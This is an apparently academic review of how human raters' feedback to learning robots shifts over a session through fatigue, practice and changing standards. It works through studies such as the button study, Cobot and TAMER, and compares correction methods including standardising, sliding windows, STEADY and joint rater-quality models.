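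Verbal labels keep the rating scale fixed only if their meaning doesn't depend on the set of clips. "Good" can mean good for this robot, so its meaning may shift along with the numbers. A label such as "moves towards the button but stops short" describes the same thing at the start and end of a session, but someone has to write such labels for every task.

A reference clip shows raters what a number stands for. If they see a clip labelled 5 before the session, they know where neutral is, and subtracting 5 from their ratings becomes easier to justify. But the reference may also pull other ratings towards its own number. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people rated chatbot replies with or without a reference text that had a value of 100. The researchers expected the reference to make ratings more consistent but also closer to 100,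 so more consistent ratings would not necessarily be more accurate. If a robot treats everything above 5 as praise, a reference clip worth 10 could do more harm than one worth 5. None of the robot studies discussed here compared ratings with and without a reference clip.

Practice clips give raters a basis for comparison before their ratings count. The clips need to include the best and worst behaviour and, if rank matters, good and bad behaviour in roughly the proportions the rater will meet later. The two raters in the worked example had seen the same extremes and still ended up 2.5 points apart. Ten three-second clips take only half a minute to watch, but if each clip is a whole attempt lasting several minutes, ten could take longer than the session.

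Random order prevents good clips from always following other good clips. The rater's standard still moves, but the errors fall on different clips by chance and behave more like noise. If each of several raters sees a different order, much of the error averages out. Shuffling helps less with a single rater, because each clip still has only one predecessor. It can also hide information that raters need. A move towards a button makes sense on its own, but a robot going back for a forgotten stirrer looks odd to someone who hasn't seen the mistake.

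### When the robot is learning

When a robot learns during the session, the rater can't see its clips in random order, because the poor ones come first and the better ones later. The two sets in the worked example could therefore be an early and a late part of the same training. The same movement would then earn a 6 early on and a 3 later, although the rater's goal hadn't changed.

COACH predicts part of this fall, because the advantage of a good action shrinks as the policy improves. But advantage is measured within a single state, whereas rank compares the action with everything the rater has watched. The best available action never has an advantage below zero, yet a rater who has seen many easier situations go well may still give it a 3. Subtracting 5 turns that rating into −2, so COACH will make the best action less likely until ratings of the alternatives offset this.

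Mixing recordings from early in training with the live clips can limit the problem. If two recordings of quality 20 and 30 join the set of mostly good clips, the middling clip becomes fourth of seven. Its rank value rises from 0.25 to 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and its rating rises from 3.1 to 4.4. The recordings can also serve as a check, because they stay the same and any steady change in their ratings must come from the rater or the surrounding clips. But they take up the rater's time, and the program must not treat their ratings as feedback on what the robot has just done.

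Another option is to save the robot's clips and have people score them in shuffled batches between rounds of training. This delays the robot's feedback, and shuffling works only within each batch. As long as the robot keeps improving, each batch will still be better than the one before it.

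## How ratings change over a session

Suppose Tessa rates a robot while it learns. Her ratings average 4 in the first ten minutes and 7 in the last ten. The robot may have improved, Tessa may have become more lenient, or both. No one can tell which from her ratings alone, because any combination of improvement and added leniency that totals three points fits them equally well. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*.

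Mistaking one for the other can mislead the robot, because it tries different actions at different times. If Tessa becomes stricter, she might give a mediocre move a 6 early on and a better move a 5 half an hour later. TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted rating, so it will choose the mediocre move until she rates that move again.

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software program of the same name that ran in a text-based online community. It introduced people to each other and started conversations and word games, and anyone present could reward or punish it. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. Its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that a learning program is getting worse.

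However, Cobot had learned what its most dedicated trainers liked. One of them gave 594 rewards and punishments, and the policy Cobot learned for this person chose their favourite word game with a probability of 0.99. This trainer still gave less feedback over time. Isbell and colleagues suggest that satisfied people stopped responding, and that others grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed. Total feedback, including punishments, also fell. If people had mainly been getting more annoyed, they would probably have sent more punishments.

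### Separating the robot from the rater

Showing early clips again can separate the two explanations. Suppose the researchers save some of the robot's first clips, which Tessa rated 4 on average, and mix them into the last ten minutes, when she rates them 5 on average. The recordings can't have improved, so one point of the three-point rise comes from her growing leniency and two from the robot's improvement. This assumes that her leniency raised all her ratings equally, and that the better clips now surrounding the old ones did not affect how she rated them.

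Repeated clips show how much a rater's scoring has changed but not why. In the button study, the second showing of every clip came exactly 100 clips after the first. By then, each rater was more tired, had more practice and knew more about what this robot could do. These changes happened together, so any of them could explain a shift in ratings between the two showings.

Changing the session could help separate the effects of fatigue, practice and a changed standard. A rest before the second showing should reduce fatigue but leave practice intact. Warm-up clips of a different robot would let people practise using the scale without showing them how good this robot is. If ratings still shifted after both changes, a changed standard would be the most likely cause. Eggers and colleagues suggest putting an unrelated task between two rating sessions, though they expect the first session to have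 some lasting influence.

### The shift in the button study

Yu and colleagues compared each person's average rating between the first and second halves of the session. They counted a change as a shift if it was more than 0.5 on the 0–10 scale, or more than 0.05 with "bad" scored as 0 and "good" as 1. Either threshold is about a tenth of a mid-scale average. Of the 90 raters, 74 shifted, 48 of them upwards. The last column gives the number whose ratings differed significantly between the halves in a separate statistical test.

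| Feedback | Shifted up | Shifted down | Within the threshold | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (45 people) | 23 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Scalar (45 people) | 25 | 16 | 4 | 27 |

The robot in the recordings was the same both times, so these shifts must come from the raters, but some could be noise. People who gave binary feedback changed their label for 23.7% of the clips. If they did so at random and were equally likely to change in either direction, the difference between a rater's two averages would have a standard error of √(0.237 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, almost as large as the threshold. About a quarter of these raters, or 12 of the 45, would then pass the threshold without any drift. 33 actually did, so drift seems real, but perhaps a third of the binary shifts could be chance.

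For scalar feedback, the check requires an assumption about the size of the changes of three or more points, which made up 22.3% of the ratings. If they were all four points, then with the one-point and two-point changes reported earlier, the average squared change would be 0.330 × 1 + 0.195 × 4 + 0.223 × 16 = 4.68. The standard error would be √(4.68 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.22, and only about 2% of raters, or one person, would pass the 0.5 threshold by chance. If the large changes were as big as those that random clicking produces, about 8%, or four people, would pass by chance, compared with the 41 who actually passed.

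Both checks treat the errors on different clips as unrelated. If a rater was in a generous mood for several clips in a row, their averages would vary more than the checks assume. If every four clips in a row shared the same error, the standard error for scalar feedback would double and about a quarter of raters would pass by chance, which is still far fewer than 41.

It is less certain which way ratings shift than that they shift at all. If people were equally likely to drift up or down, a split as uneven as 48 to 26 would be unusual (p ≈ 0.015). But the 25 to 16 split for scalar feedback alone could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

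The test in the last column has a different weakness. Yu and colleagues used the rank-sum test again, which ignores that each clip's two ratings are paired. Suppose someone rates every clip one point higher the second time. Comparing the ratings clip by clip would make the shift obvious. But if the ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between the two averages is only about 2.4 standard errors under this test, which may not be significant after correcting for 45 comparisons. The counts of 15 and 27 are therefore probably too low.

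The higher count for scalar feedback doesn't mean that those raters drifted more, since binary feedback hides small changes.

The same arithmetic gives roughly how many repeated clips a researcher needs to detect drift in one person. With ten clips, the standard error of the average shift is √(4.68 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.68, so a one-point drift is hard to distinguish from noise. With 40, the standard error falls to about 0.34, and a one-point drift is about three standard errors. Showing 40 three-second clips a second time takes two minutes, plus the time to rate them.

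### Fatigue and boredom

A tired rater may give fewer ratings or different ones. Missing ratings only slow down learning in a program such as COACH, but careless ratings can teach it the wrong thing.

Of the two changes, the drop in the number of ratings is better documented. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, write that teachers give less feedback as learning progresses and attribute this to boredom, fatigue or both. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that people may instead give less feedback because the learner needs less correction, which seems to have happened with Cobot's trainers.

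In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tried to win back the attention of students who were training a program to play Tetris. The students pressed keys to score each move from −4 to 4, or did nothing. For 30 of them, the program deliberately played worse when their feedback became less frequent. For another 30, it played worse at times unrelated to their feedback, and for 19, it always made the move it considered best. If people had stopped responding only because they were tired, bad moves should not have brought them back.

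Across all the trainers, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they responded. Among the 36 trainers whose programs learned to play well, those whose program misbehaved in response to them gave more feedback than those whose program always tried its best, but the difference fell short of the usual significance threshold. The misbehaving programs also ended up playing worse overall.

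In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 27 of 57 students knew that the program was learning from them, and the other 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. Knox and colleagues had expected the first group to slack off once the program played reasonably well, but both groups responded about equally often and their programs learned about equally well. The data favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one on both measures. This gives some reason to think that the button study's results apply to live teaching, even though its raters knew they were watching recordings. It doesn't show that people in the two situations would choose the same numbers.

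Raters in the button study had to rate each clip before seeing the next one, so fatigue could only have appeared in the ratings. Faster responses and longer runs of the same score are possible signs of fatigue, but both have other explanations.

Agreement can fall over time even among trained annotators. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches over about ten weeks. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, which is much like the boundary a robot draws between criticism and praise.

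The students also labelled faster, with the typical gap between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But speed alone was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. Most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labelling without paying much attention. However, about 15% of the final labels were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and shuffling labels in those proportions would give an average run of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 1.6. The later runs are only slightly longer than that, and a student who started using one label more often would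 produce longer runs even while paying full attention.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Labelling times were more spread out in the later batches, which the researchers link to coursework deadlines. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together, which would also raise agreement. Since nobody labelled the same tweet twice, it is impossible to tell whose standard changed.

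The button study avoids part of this problem. Its second half repeated the clips from the first half in the same order, so any longer runs of identical scores there couldn't come from the robot's behaviour. But Yu and colleagues don't report run lengths or response times for individual clips, so the study provides no measure of the raters' fatigue.

There is also good evidence that people can repeat a task for a long time without getting worse. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed the work of people on Mechanical Turk who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind.

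| Task | People | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical person in the first group had worked for about 23 hours, compared with half an hour in the button study. People also got faster, but they could take a break or quit whenever they liked, so those who tired early may have dropped out before reaching 100 tasks. The tasks also had answers that others could check, and a person can keep recognising correct descriptions for months while still changing their mind about whether a robot's move deserves a 6 or a 7.

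Facial expressions may fade during a session even if opinions don't. For *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) filmed 72 people playing six games of Space Invaders with a humanoid robot, and used software to measure how strongly their facial muscles were moving. People reacted more when the robot's spaceship came to help them in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. But in the later games the robot helped only once, at the end, after clearing its own side of the screen, so people may have been reacting to a different kind of help.

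In the second group, expressions weakened slightly over the robot's 24 actions. The correlations were low, and people became more expressive within each series of four actions before a photograph. Candon and colleagues analysed only the faces for changes over time, and someone who stops smiling at the robot's jokes may still give its performance the same score. Their results therefore matter mainly for robots that learn from expressions.

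### Practice

Practice changes ratings when people learn how the scale, the task or the robot works. It can also make people faster, so response time is an ambiguous sign of fatigue. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children gave feedback to a robot that was learning two educational games. In a game about parts of the body, their median time per round fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 seconds in the last five. In a grammar game, the change wasn't significant. The children's feedback was correct 89% of the time in the first game and 74% in the second, but these averages cover the whole session. To tell practice from carelessness, we would need to know whether accuracy fell as the children got faster.

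Practice could have raised ratings in the button study. Raters who had only seen a human press the button may at first see a short move to the right as a failure to press anything. After a few attempts, they know that the robot works in small steps and may give the same move a higher score. Warm-up clips would be an easy way to test this guess. If it is right, ratings should shift less among people who have already seen the robot complete a few attempts.

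### When ratings follow the robot's progress

Raters may also change their standard because the robot has changed. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with the virtual dog and the slider that ran from −50 to 50. Online workers had to teach the dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them an example. The bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

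Each person then watched three walks and responded to every step. On the first two, the dog behaved as described. On the third, every dog took the detour, so everyone saw the same first step. Their responses to it depended on what the dog had done before:

| Earlier behaviour | Average response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

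People who had seen a dog behave badly gave the same step mild praise, while the others criticised it. The responses after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not give the number of participants alongside these results, but the test statistic for the "alright" group would require at least about a dozen people.

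The researchers interpret the result as evidence that ratings resemble the advantage, but the fit is only partial. When a dog always takes the detour, taking it again is no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so the advantage is zero, yet people punished it. They may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of criticism. A detour after good behaviour is a step backwards and should have received the harshest response, but it didn't. The main result could also be explained by a contrast effect, in which the detour looked better because it followed two bad walks.

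If someone's ratings did follow the advantage, they would change a great deal over a session. In the earlier example of the robot arm, moving right had a Q-value of 9.5 and going down too early had a Q-value of −1. If the robot moves right with probability p and otherwise goes down, then

average of the policy = p × 9.5 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 10.5p − 1

advantage of moving right = 9.5 − (10.5p − 1) = 10.5 × (1 − p)

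To turn the advantage into a rating, let 5 be neutral and let the largest possible advantage, 10.5, earn a 10.

| Chance of moving right | Advantage of moving right | Rating for moving right | Rating for going down | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The rater wants the same thing throughout, but the rating for moving right falls from 9 to 5. The average rating stays at 5 while the robot goes from mostly failing to always succeeding, so a graph of the ratings would show no progress.

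The fall in ratings is useful to COACH. A high rating early on means the robot should move right much more often, and a neutral rating at the end means it has nothing left to gain there. Going down becomes a worse mistake as the alternative improves, so its rating falls too. If a program raised the final ratings by four points, COACH would treat a premature push downwards as a slight mistake (4 − 5 = −1) when the rater meant a serious one (0 − 5 = −5).

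The same ratings would mislead TAMER. Suppose a third action has a Q-value of 4. While the robot still moves down nearly every time, this action is an improvement and earns about 7.4. Once the robot reliably moves right, the same action would earn about 2.4. But if the robot hasn't tried it recently, TAMER still predicts 7.4. This is higher than the 5 for moving right, so the robot switches to the worse action until the rater marks it down. Knox and Stone recommend giving recent ratings more weight because they believe a trainer's standard changes during a session, though they do not test this. The extra weight helps TAMER update its predictions for actions the robot still tries, but not for those it has stopped trying.

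Repeating clips doesn't solve this problem either. Between the first and last rows of the table, the ratings for moving right and for going down both fall by four points, just as they would if the rater had become four points stricter for no reason. One way to distinguish these cases would be to pause the robot's learning for a few minutes and repeat some clips during the pause. The advantages can't change while the policy is fixed, so a rater who has already seen enough to judge that policy should give the same ratings throughout. Any drift during the pause would point to fatigue or some other cause.

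The button study resembles one long pause, because the robot's behaviour was fixed. But raters can only judge a policy by watching it, so their estimate of it may change even if the policy doesn't. Yu and colleagues suggest that ratings tended to rise because the task was simple and people expected the robot to do well. In the table, someone who at first assumes that the robot will move right 80% of the time gives that move a 6 and the wrong one a 1. After seeing half the attempts fail, they might lower their estimate to 50% and give a 7.5 and a 2.5, which raises every rating by 1.5 points. Ratings from someone who had expected too little of the robot would fall instead, so changing expectations could account for drift in both directions. Yu and colleagues did not ask what people expected, which would have been a simple way to check.

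### Over days and weeks

A household robot would have the same teacher for months, and recent studies have begun to follow people over longer periods. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes blind people who used a navigation robot over three weeks. The reported statistics are consistent with six participants. Each week they agreed more strongly that the robot, rather than they, should ask other people to move or to help. Their confidence ratings showed no reliable trend, and some people's rose one week and fell the next. Several of these changes coincided with larger crowds or young children running around, so a change between days may come from the surroundings rather than from the robot or the rater's standard.

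In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one person went running repeatedly with a robot that set the pace. His ratings stayed roughly constant from session to session, except that his willingness to use the robot again rose slightly. The researchers see this as an early sign that his good opinion of the robot was not due to novelty, but one runner is too few to tell how people usually respond.

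Trained examiners can keep a fairly steady standard for longer, as those in the British medical examination did. Their severity probably changed even less between earlier and later examinations than estimated, because some of the estimated change must be error.

*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) uses a design that could help isolate the effect of practice. People who care for older adults teach a pair of robot arms by showing them what to do. Only one group begins with a visit to gain teaching experience, and the researchers compare how well each group predicts the robot's performance. A study of numeric ratings could use the same design and have both groups rate a fixed set of clips at every visit. Researchers could use these ratings to measure how far each person's standard had moved since the last visit, then compare the groups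 to estimate how much of that movement came from practice.

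## Rescaling ratings before the robot learns

A program can correct ratings before the robot learns from them by shifting them, stretching them or sorting them into good and bad. But a high rating can come from a lenient rater or from a good performance by the robot, and correcting for leniency can also erase the evidence of that performance.

### Three simple corrections

Suppose Lena rates eight clips of a robot arm while it learns, and always scores two points too high. The reference column shows her ratings with those two points subtracted. In that column, the first four clips are bad (below the neutral rating of 5) and the last four are good (above it).

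| Clip | Reference | Lena's rating | Minus 5 | Standardised | Compared with the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1.30 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | −0.93 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1.30 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | +1 | −0.19 | good |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | +4 | +0.93 | good |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | +5 | +1.30 | good |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | +3 | +0.56 | bad |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | +4 | +0.93 | bad |

**Subtracting the midpoint** provides the negative numbers that TAMER needs but doesn't correct the rater's errors. Because Lena rates leniently, her mild criticism of clip 4 becomes praise. The method does preserve the robot's full improvement, with the average rising from −1 in the first half to +4 in the second.

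**Standardising** adjusts to each rater:

standardised rating = (rating − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

Lena's average is 6.5 and her standard deviation is 2.69. Her two extra points raise her average as much as they raise each rating, so subtracting the average removes them. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for a rater who stretches or squeezes the scale. All eight signs now match the reference.

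They match because the robot happened to do about as much badly as it did well. If Lena had rated only the last four clips, her average would have been 9, and clip 7 would have received −1.41 even though it was good. Standardising treats a rater's average clip as neutral, so it turns some of an excellent robot's ratings into criticism and some of a hopeless robot's ratings into praise.

A robot that learns during the session can't wait for Lena's final average either. If the program standardises the first four ratings and the last four separately, each batch averages zero and the five-point improvement disappears. Clip 4 becomes +1.63 and clip 7 becomes −1.41. If the two clips showed different actions in the same state, TAMER would learn to choose the worse action.

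Li and Bampis showed in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) that standardising removes only part of a rater's influence, because the standard deviation mixes real differences between clips with the rater's inconsistency. Suppose the clips' quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and two raters add noise with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Their ratings then have standard deviations of √(9 + 1) = 3.16 and √(9 + 16) = 5. After standardising, a clip 3 points above average gets about 0.95 from the first rater and 0.60 from the second, on average. Noise makes up 10% of the variance in the first rater's standardised ratings and 64% in the second's, but both sets have the same spread, so a plain average gives them equal influence.

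**A sliding window** compares each rating with the average of recent ones. In the last column of the table, a rating counts as good if it is higher than the average of the previous three. This removes slow drift because the average moves with the rater's standard, but the average also moves with the robot's progress. Clip 4 counts as good because the clips before it were terrible, and clips 7 and 8 count as bad because they follow even better ones.

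A longer window erases less improvement but takes longer to adjust to drift. No window length solves the identification problem.

Subtracting the recent average removes the robot's overall improvement from the ratings, which can be useful for COACH. If Lena keeps a fixed standard, her rating minus the recent average is a rough estimate of the advantage, which is what COACH needs. The estimate is rough because the window mixes many states. If her ratings already follow the advantage, as in the earlier example where they always averaged 5, the subtraction changes almost nothing.

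### How STEADY sorts ratings

Yu and colleagues designed STEADY ("Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics") to find where each rater divides good from bad. They reason that people associate a range of numbers with each level of quality, so a rater's scores should form at least two groups, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they don't. STEADY estimates the two groups from the scores alone, then gives each new score a label and a weight. The learning program receives the weight multiplied by +1 or −1 instead of the original rating.

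The first 20 ratings start the two groups. Those above their average go into the good group and the rest into the bad group.

STEADY then tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it where it leaves the groups farther apart. It measures this with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group into the other. When every good score is higher than every bad one, this is the difference between the two groups' averages. For example, if the good group contains 8 and 9 and the bad group contains 2 and 3, the distance is 6.

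| New rating | Distance if it joins the good group | Distance if it joins the bad group | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.67 − 2.50 = 5.17 | 8.50 − 3.67 = 4.83 | good |
| 5 | 7.33 − 2.50 = 4.83 | 8.50 − 3.33 = 5.17 | bad |

The cutoff is 5.5, halfway between the two averages. If the rater were two points more lenient throughout, both averages and the cutoff would rise by two points, so STEADY corrects for a constant offset.

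By definition, the cutoff lies closer to the average of the smaller group when the groups differ in size. With 15 good ratings averaging 8 and 5 bad ratings averaging 3, it is about 4.4, below the midpoint of 5.5. A robot that mostly does well can therefore keep getting mostly good labels, whereas a sliding window would soon label many of its clips bad.

If STEADY starts its groups with Lena's first four ratings, which average 4, the 6 goes into the good group and the others into the bad group. STEADY then labels all of the last four clips good, including the two that the sliding window got wrong. It still mislabels clip 4, because splitting the first ratings at their average puts some of them in the good group however badly the robot began.

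Drift is harder for STEADY to correct. Its published steps move ratings between groups but never discard old ones. If a rater becomes two points more lenient halfway through a session and the robot's performance stays the same, the group averages rise by only about one point by the end. STEADY lags behind the rater, and the lag grows as old ratings accumulate.

When a new rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY tries to reduce the overlap between them. It moves the lowest good score to the bad group and the highest bad score to the good group, unless the new rating is one of those two. If the lowest good score is 5 and the highest bad score is 6, the swap puts them in the right order. But the rule, as described, does not check the order first, so if the lowest good score is 6 and the highest bad score is 5, the swap creates an overlap.

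This could happen often. If the groups average 8 and 3 and both have a standard deviation of 1.5, every rating from 4 to 7 meets the condition. The exchange affects only how STEADY sorts later ratings, because the robot has already learned from the earlier labels.

### A sign in the weighting formula

The weight depends on where a score lies within its own group. Let A be the share of the group between the two groups' averages, and B the share between the group's own average and the new score. For a score on the far side of its group's average, such as a 9 when good scores average 8,

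weight = 1 + A + B

For a score on the side facing the other group, such as a 7, Yu and colleagues' Equation 3 is printed as

weight = 1 − A + B

The conference paper and the preprint have the same signs. The table shows the weights when good scores follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad scores average 3, which makes A 0.5. The last two columns show two possible corrections to Equation 3.

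| Score | As printed | With 1 − A − B | With 1 + A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 9 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

With the printed formula, a 6 counts as stronger praise than a 7, although it is closer to the bad scores. Yu and colleagues describe the weight as decreasing in this case, so a misprint seems likely. Changing the last sign makes the weight fall towards zero near the bad group, but it still drops suddenly from about 1.5 to 0.5 at the group's average. Swapping both signs removes the jump, and the weight then falls smoothly from 1.5 to 1. The paper does not show which formula produced its results. The good and bad labels are the same in every version of the formula.

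### Testing STEADY on the button task

To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues used the ratings from their 90-person study to train robots with TAMER. They compared five ways to prepare the ratings and trained 45 models for each, one on each person's ratings. Every model started untrained and learned from each rating once, in the same order. The researchers then ran each model ten times on the real robot and added up the programmed rewards it earned, which could range from −50 to 14.

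| Ratings used for comparison | How much higher STEADY's average return was |
|---|---|
| Binary feedback from the other 45 people | 4.22 |
| Scalar feedback minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scalar feedback, good if above 5 and otherwise bad | 4.99 |
| Scalar feedback, good if above the average in a 20-rating window and otherwise bad | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Pressing the button earns 10 points, so an advantage of 4.22 equals roughly four more successful presses in every ten runs, if nothing else changed.

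The sliding window did worst, even though the researchers had tried lengths from 1 to 200 before choosing 20. The robot in the clips wasn't learning, so there was no steady improvement for the window to erase. Natural runs of good and bad moves may explain the poor result, since the 100 clips came from six attempts and a window of 20 covers little more than one attempt.

The table also shows that the size of the raw ratings helped little. Models trained on ratings split into two groups at 5, which discards the difference between a 6 and a 10, did 0.13 points better on average than models trained on the ratings minus 5. Both did slightly worse than models trained on binary feedback. STEADY's advantage could therefore come from a better cutoff, better weights or both. Training another set of robots on its labels with every weight set to 1 would show how much the weights contribute.

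The comparison leaves out standardising each person's ratings. Like STEADY, standardising corrects a constant offset. It also keeps the relative differences between ratings and takes one line of code. Without testing STEADY against it, we can't tell whether STEADY's extra steps are worthwhile. They might be, because standardising places the cutoff at the rater's average, while STEADY can place it elsewhere.

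Yu and colleagues expect the result to extend to harder tasks and other learning methods because STEADY changes only the ratings, not the learning program. But they tested STEADY with only one method on one easy task, and they acknowledge that their short sessions did not address changes over longer periods. They describe a version with more than two groups but tested only two.

The STEADY experiments did not directly test whether the method removed drift. The higher returns could come entirely from correcting differences between people. The data would allow a direct test, because every rater scored the same 100 clips twice. If STEADY removes drift, its labels for a rater's two viewings of a clip should match more often than labels from a fixed cutoff equally well suited to that rater. Testing whether STEADY also preserves a learning robot's improvement would require ratings from live training,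 since the recordings can't show this.

### Estimating clips and raters together

All the corrections so far use one person's ratings at a time. When several people rate the same clips, a program can use their disagreements to separate the rater from the robot. Researchers who test video quality have this problem too, because some viewers are pickier than others. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, use this model:

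rating = quality of the clip + offset of the rater + random error

Each rater has a constant offset and a typical size of random error. The earlier model by Li and Bampis also allows some content to be harder to judge than the rest. Both methods look for the values that make the actual ratings most probable. The simpler one proceeds as follows:

1. Take each clip's average rating as a first estimate of its quality.
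2. Estimate each rater's offset as the average difference between their ratings and those qualities.
3. Estimate each rater's noise as the standard deviation of what is left over.
4. Subtract the offsets and average the ratings of each clip again, giving each rater a weight of 1 ÷ noise².
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the qualities barely change.

Suppose Lena and a second rater, Hugo, both rate clips A, B and C, while only Lena rates D and only Hugo rates E.

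| Clip | Lena | Hugo | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | – | 6 |
| E | – | 5 | 7 |

Lena scores the shared clips four points higher than Hugo. If their offsets add up to zero, hers is +2 and his is −2. Subtracting each teacher's offset from their ratings changes Lena's 8 for D to a 6 and Hugo's 5 for E to a 7, so E is the better clip despite its lower raw rating.

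This works only because Lena and Hugo rated some of the same clips. If Lena had rated only D and Hugo only E, the 8 could have come from a fair rater scoring a good clip or a lenient rater scoring a mediocre one. When two raters share no clips, a third who shares some with each can connect them, as with the medical examiners.

Like the model of the medical examination, this one would fit equally well if every quality were one point higher and every offset one point lower. Li, Bampis and colleagues illustrate this with 30 raters and 200 videos of 20 different scenes. This gives 6,000 ratings for only 280 unknown values, but the equations still need one more condition to have a unique solution. They therefore assume that the offsets average zero, reasoning that an upward bias shared by all raters is equivalent to no bias.

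That is enough to compare clips, but a robot may also need to know which ones deserve praise. Clip B gets a 5 only because the method assumes that Lena and Hugo err equally in opposite directions. If Hugo is right and Lena is four points too generous, B is a 3. A learning method that uses only the order of ratings avoids this problem, but TAMER does not.

Estimating noise also takes more data than estimating offsets. With two raters and one rating each per clip, any disagreement left after removing the offsets could come from either person. Repeated clips or more raters can show who is less consistent. Suppose Lena's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and Hugo's has a standard deviation of 2. Her weight is then 1 and his 0.25. If their corrected ratings for another clip are 6 and 3, its estimated quality is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25 = 5.4, compared with 4.5 for a plain average.

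### How well it works for videos

Li and colleagues compared their model with plain averaging and two standard procedures on 22 sets of ratings. Their model fitted best on all 22, by a measure that penalises extra parameters. It was especially useful when some raters' scores were meaningless. In one set, a software fault had shuffled four people's scores. The standard rules for rejecting unreliable raters identified three of them, while the model estimated very high noise for all four and so gave their scores little weight.

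In a crowdsourced test run by Netflix, 1,859 ten-second videos received about 290 ratings each. The researchers estimated every video's quality from all the ratings, then again from a random 10% of them. The two sets of estimates agreed most closely when the researchers used joint estimation. This agreement shows that the method's estimates were stable, but not that they were accurate, because nobody knew the videos' true quality. In a carefully controlled laboratory test, the choice of method made little difference.

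Joint estimation did no better than simpler methods when Li and Bampis replaced individual scores at random instead of corrupting all of one person's scores. The method can detect that Hugo is unreliable, but not that an otherwise careful rater clicked the wrong number on clip 37.

### Models for examiners

The model behind the severity estimates for British medical examiners, a many-facet Rasch model, also estimates performances and raters together. For robot clips, its equation becomes:

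log-odds of giving a score instead of the one below = quality of the clip − severity of the rater − height of the step

Suppose a clip has a quality of 1 and the step from 6 to 7 has a height of 0.5. Lena is lenient, with a severity of −0.5, and Hugo is strict, with a severity of 0.5. Lena's log-odds of giving a 7 rather than a 6 are 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so when she gives one of the two, she gives the 7 about 73% of the time. Hugo's log-odds are 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so he gives the 7 half the time.

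This model improves on the video model by allowing unequal steps between scores. If people find it harder to move from 6 to 7 than from 3 to 4, the model can estimate a larger step there. It also assigns a probability to each available score, so it never predicts a score outside the scale, such as 11.

*Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024) describes versions of the many-facet model that give each rater their own step heights and consistency. Individual step heights can capture people who stay near the middle of the scale or favour its ends, but they add many values to estimate. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten steps, so the 45 people who gave scalar feedback in the button study would need up to 450 step heights. Each person gave only 200 ratings, and someone who rarely clicks 1 or 2 provides little information about the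 step between them.

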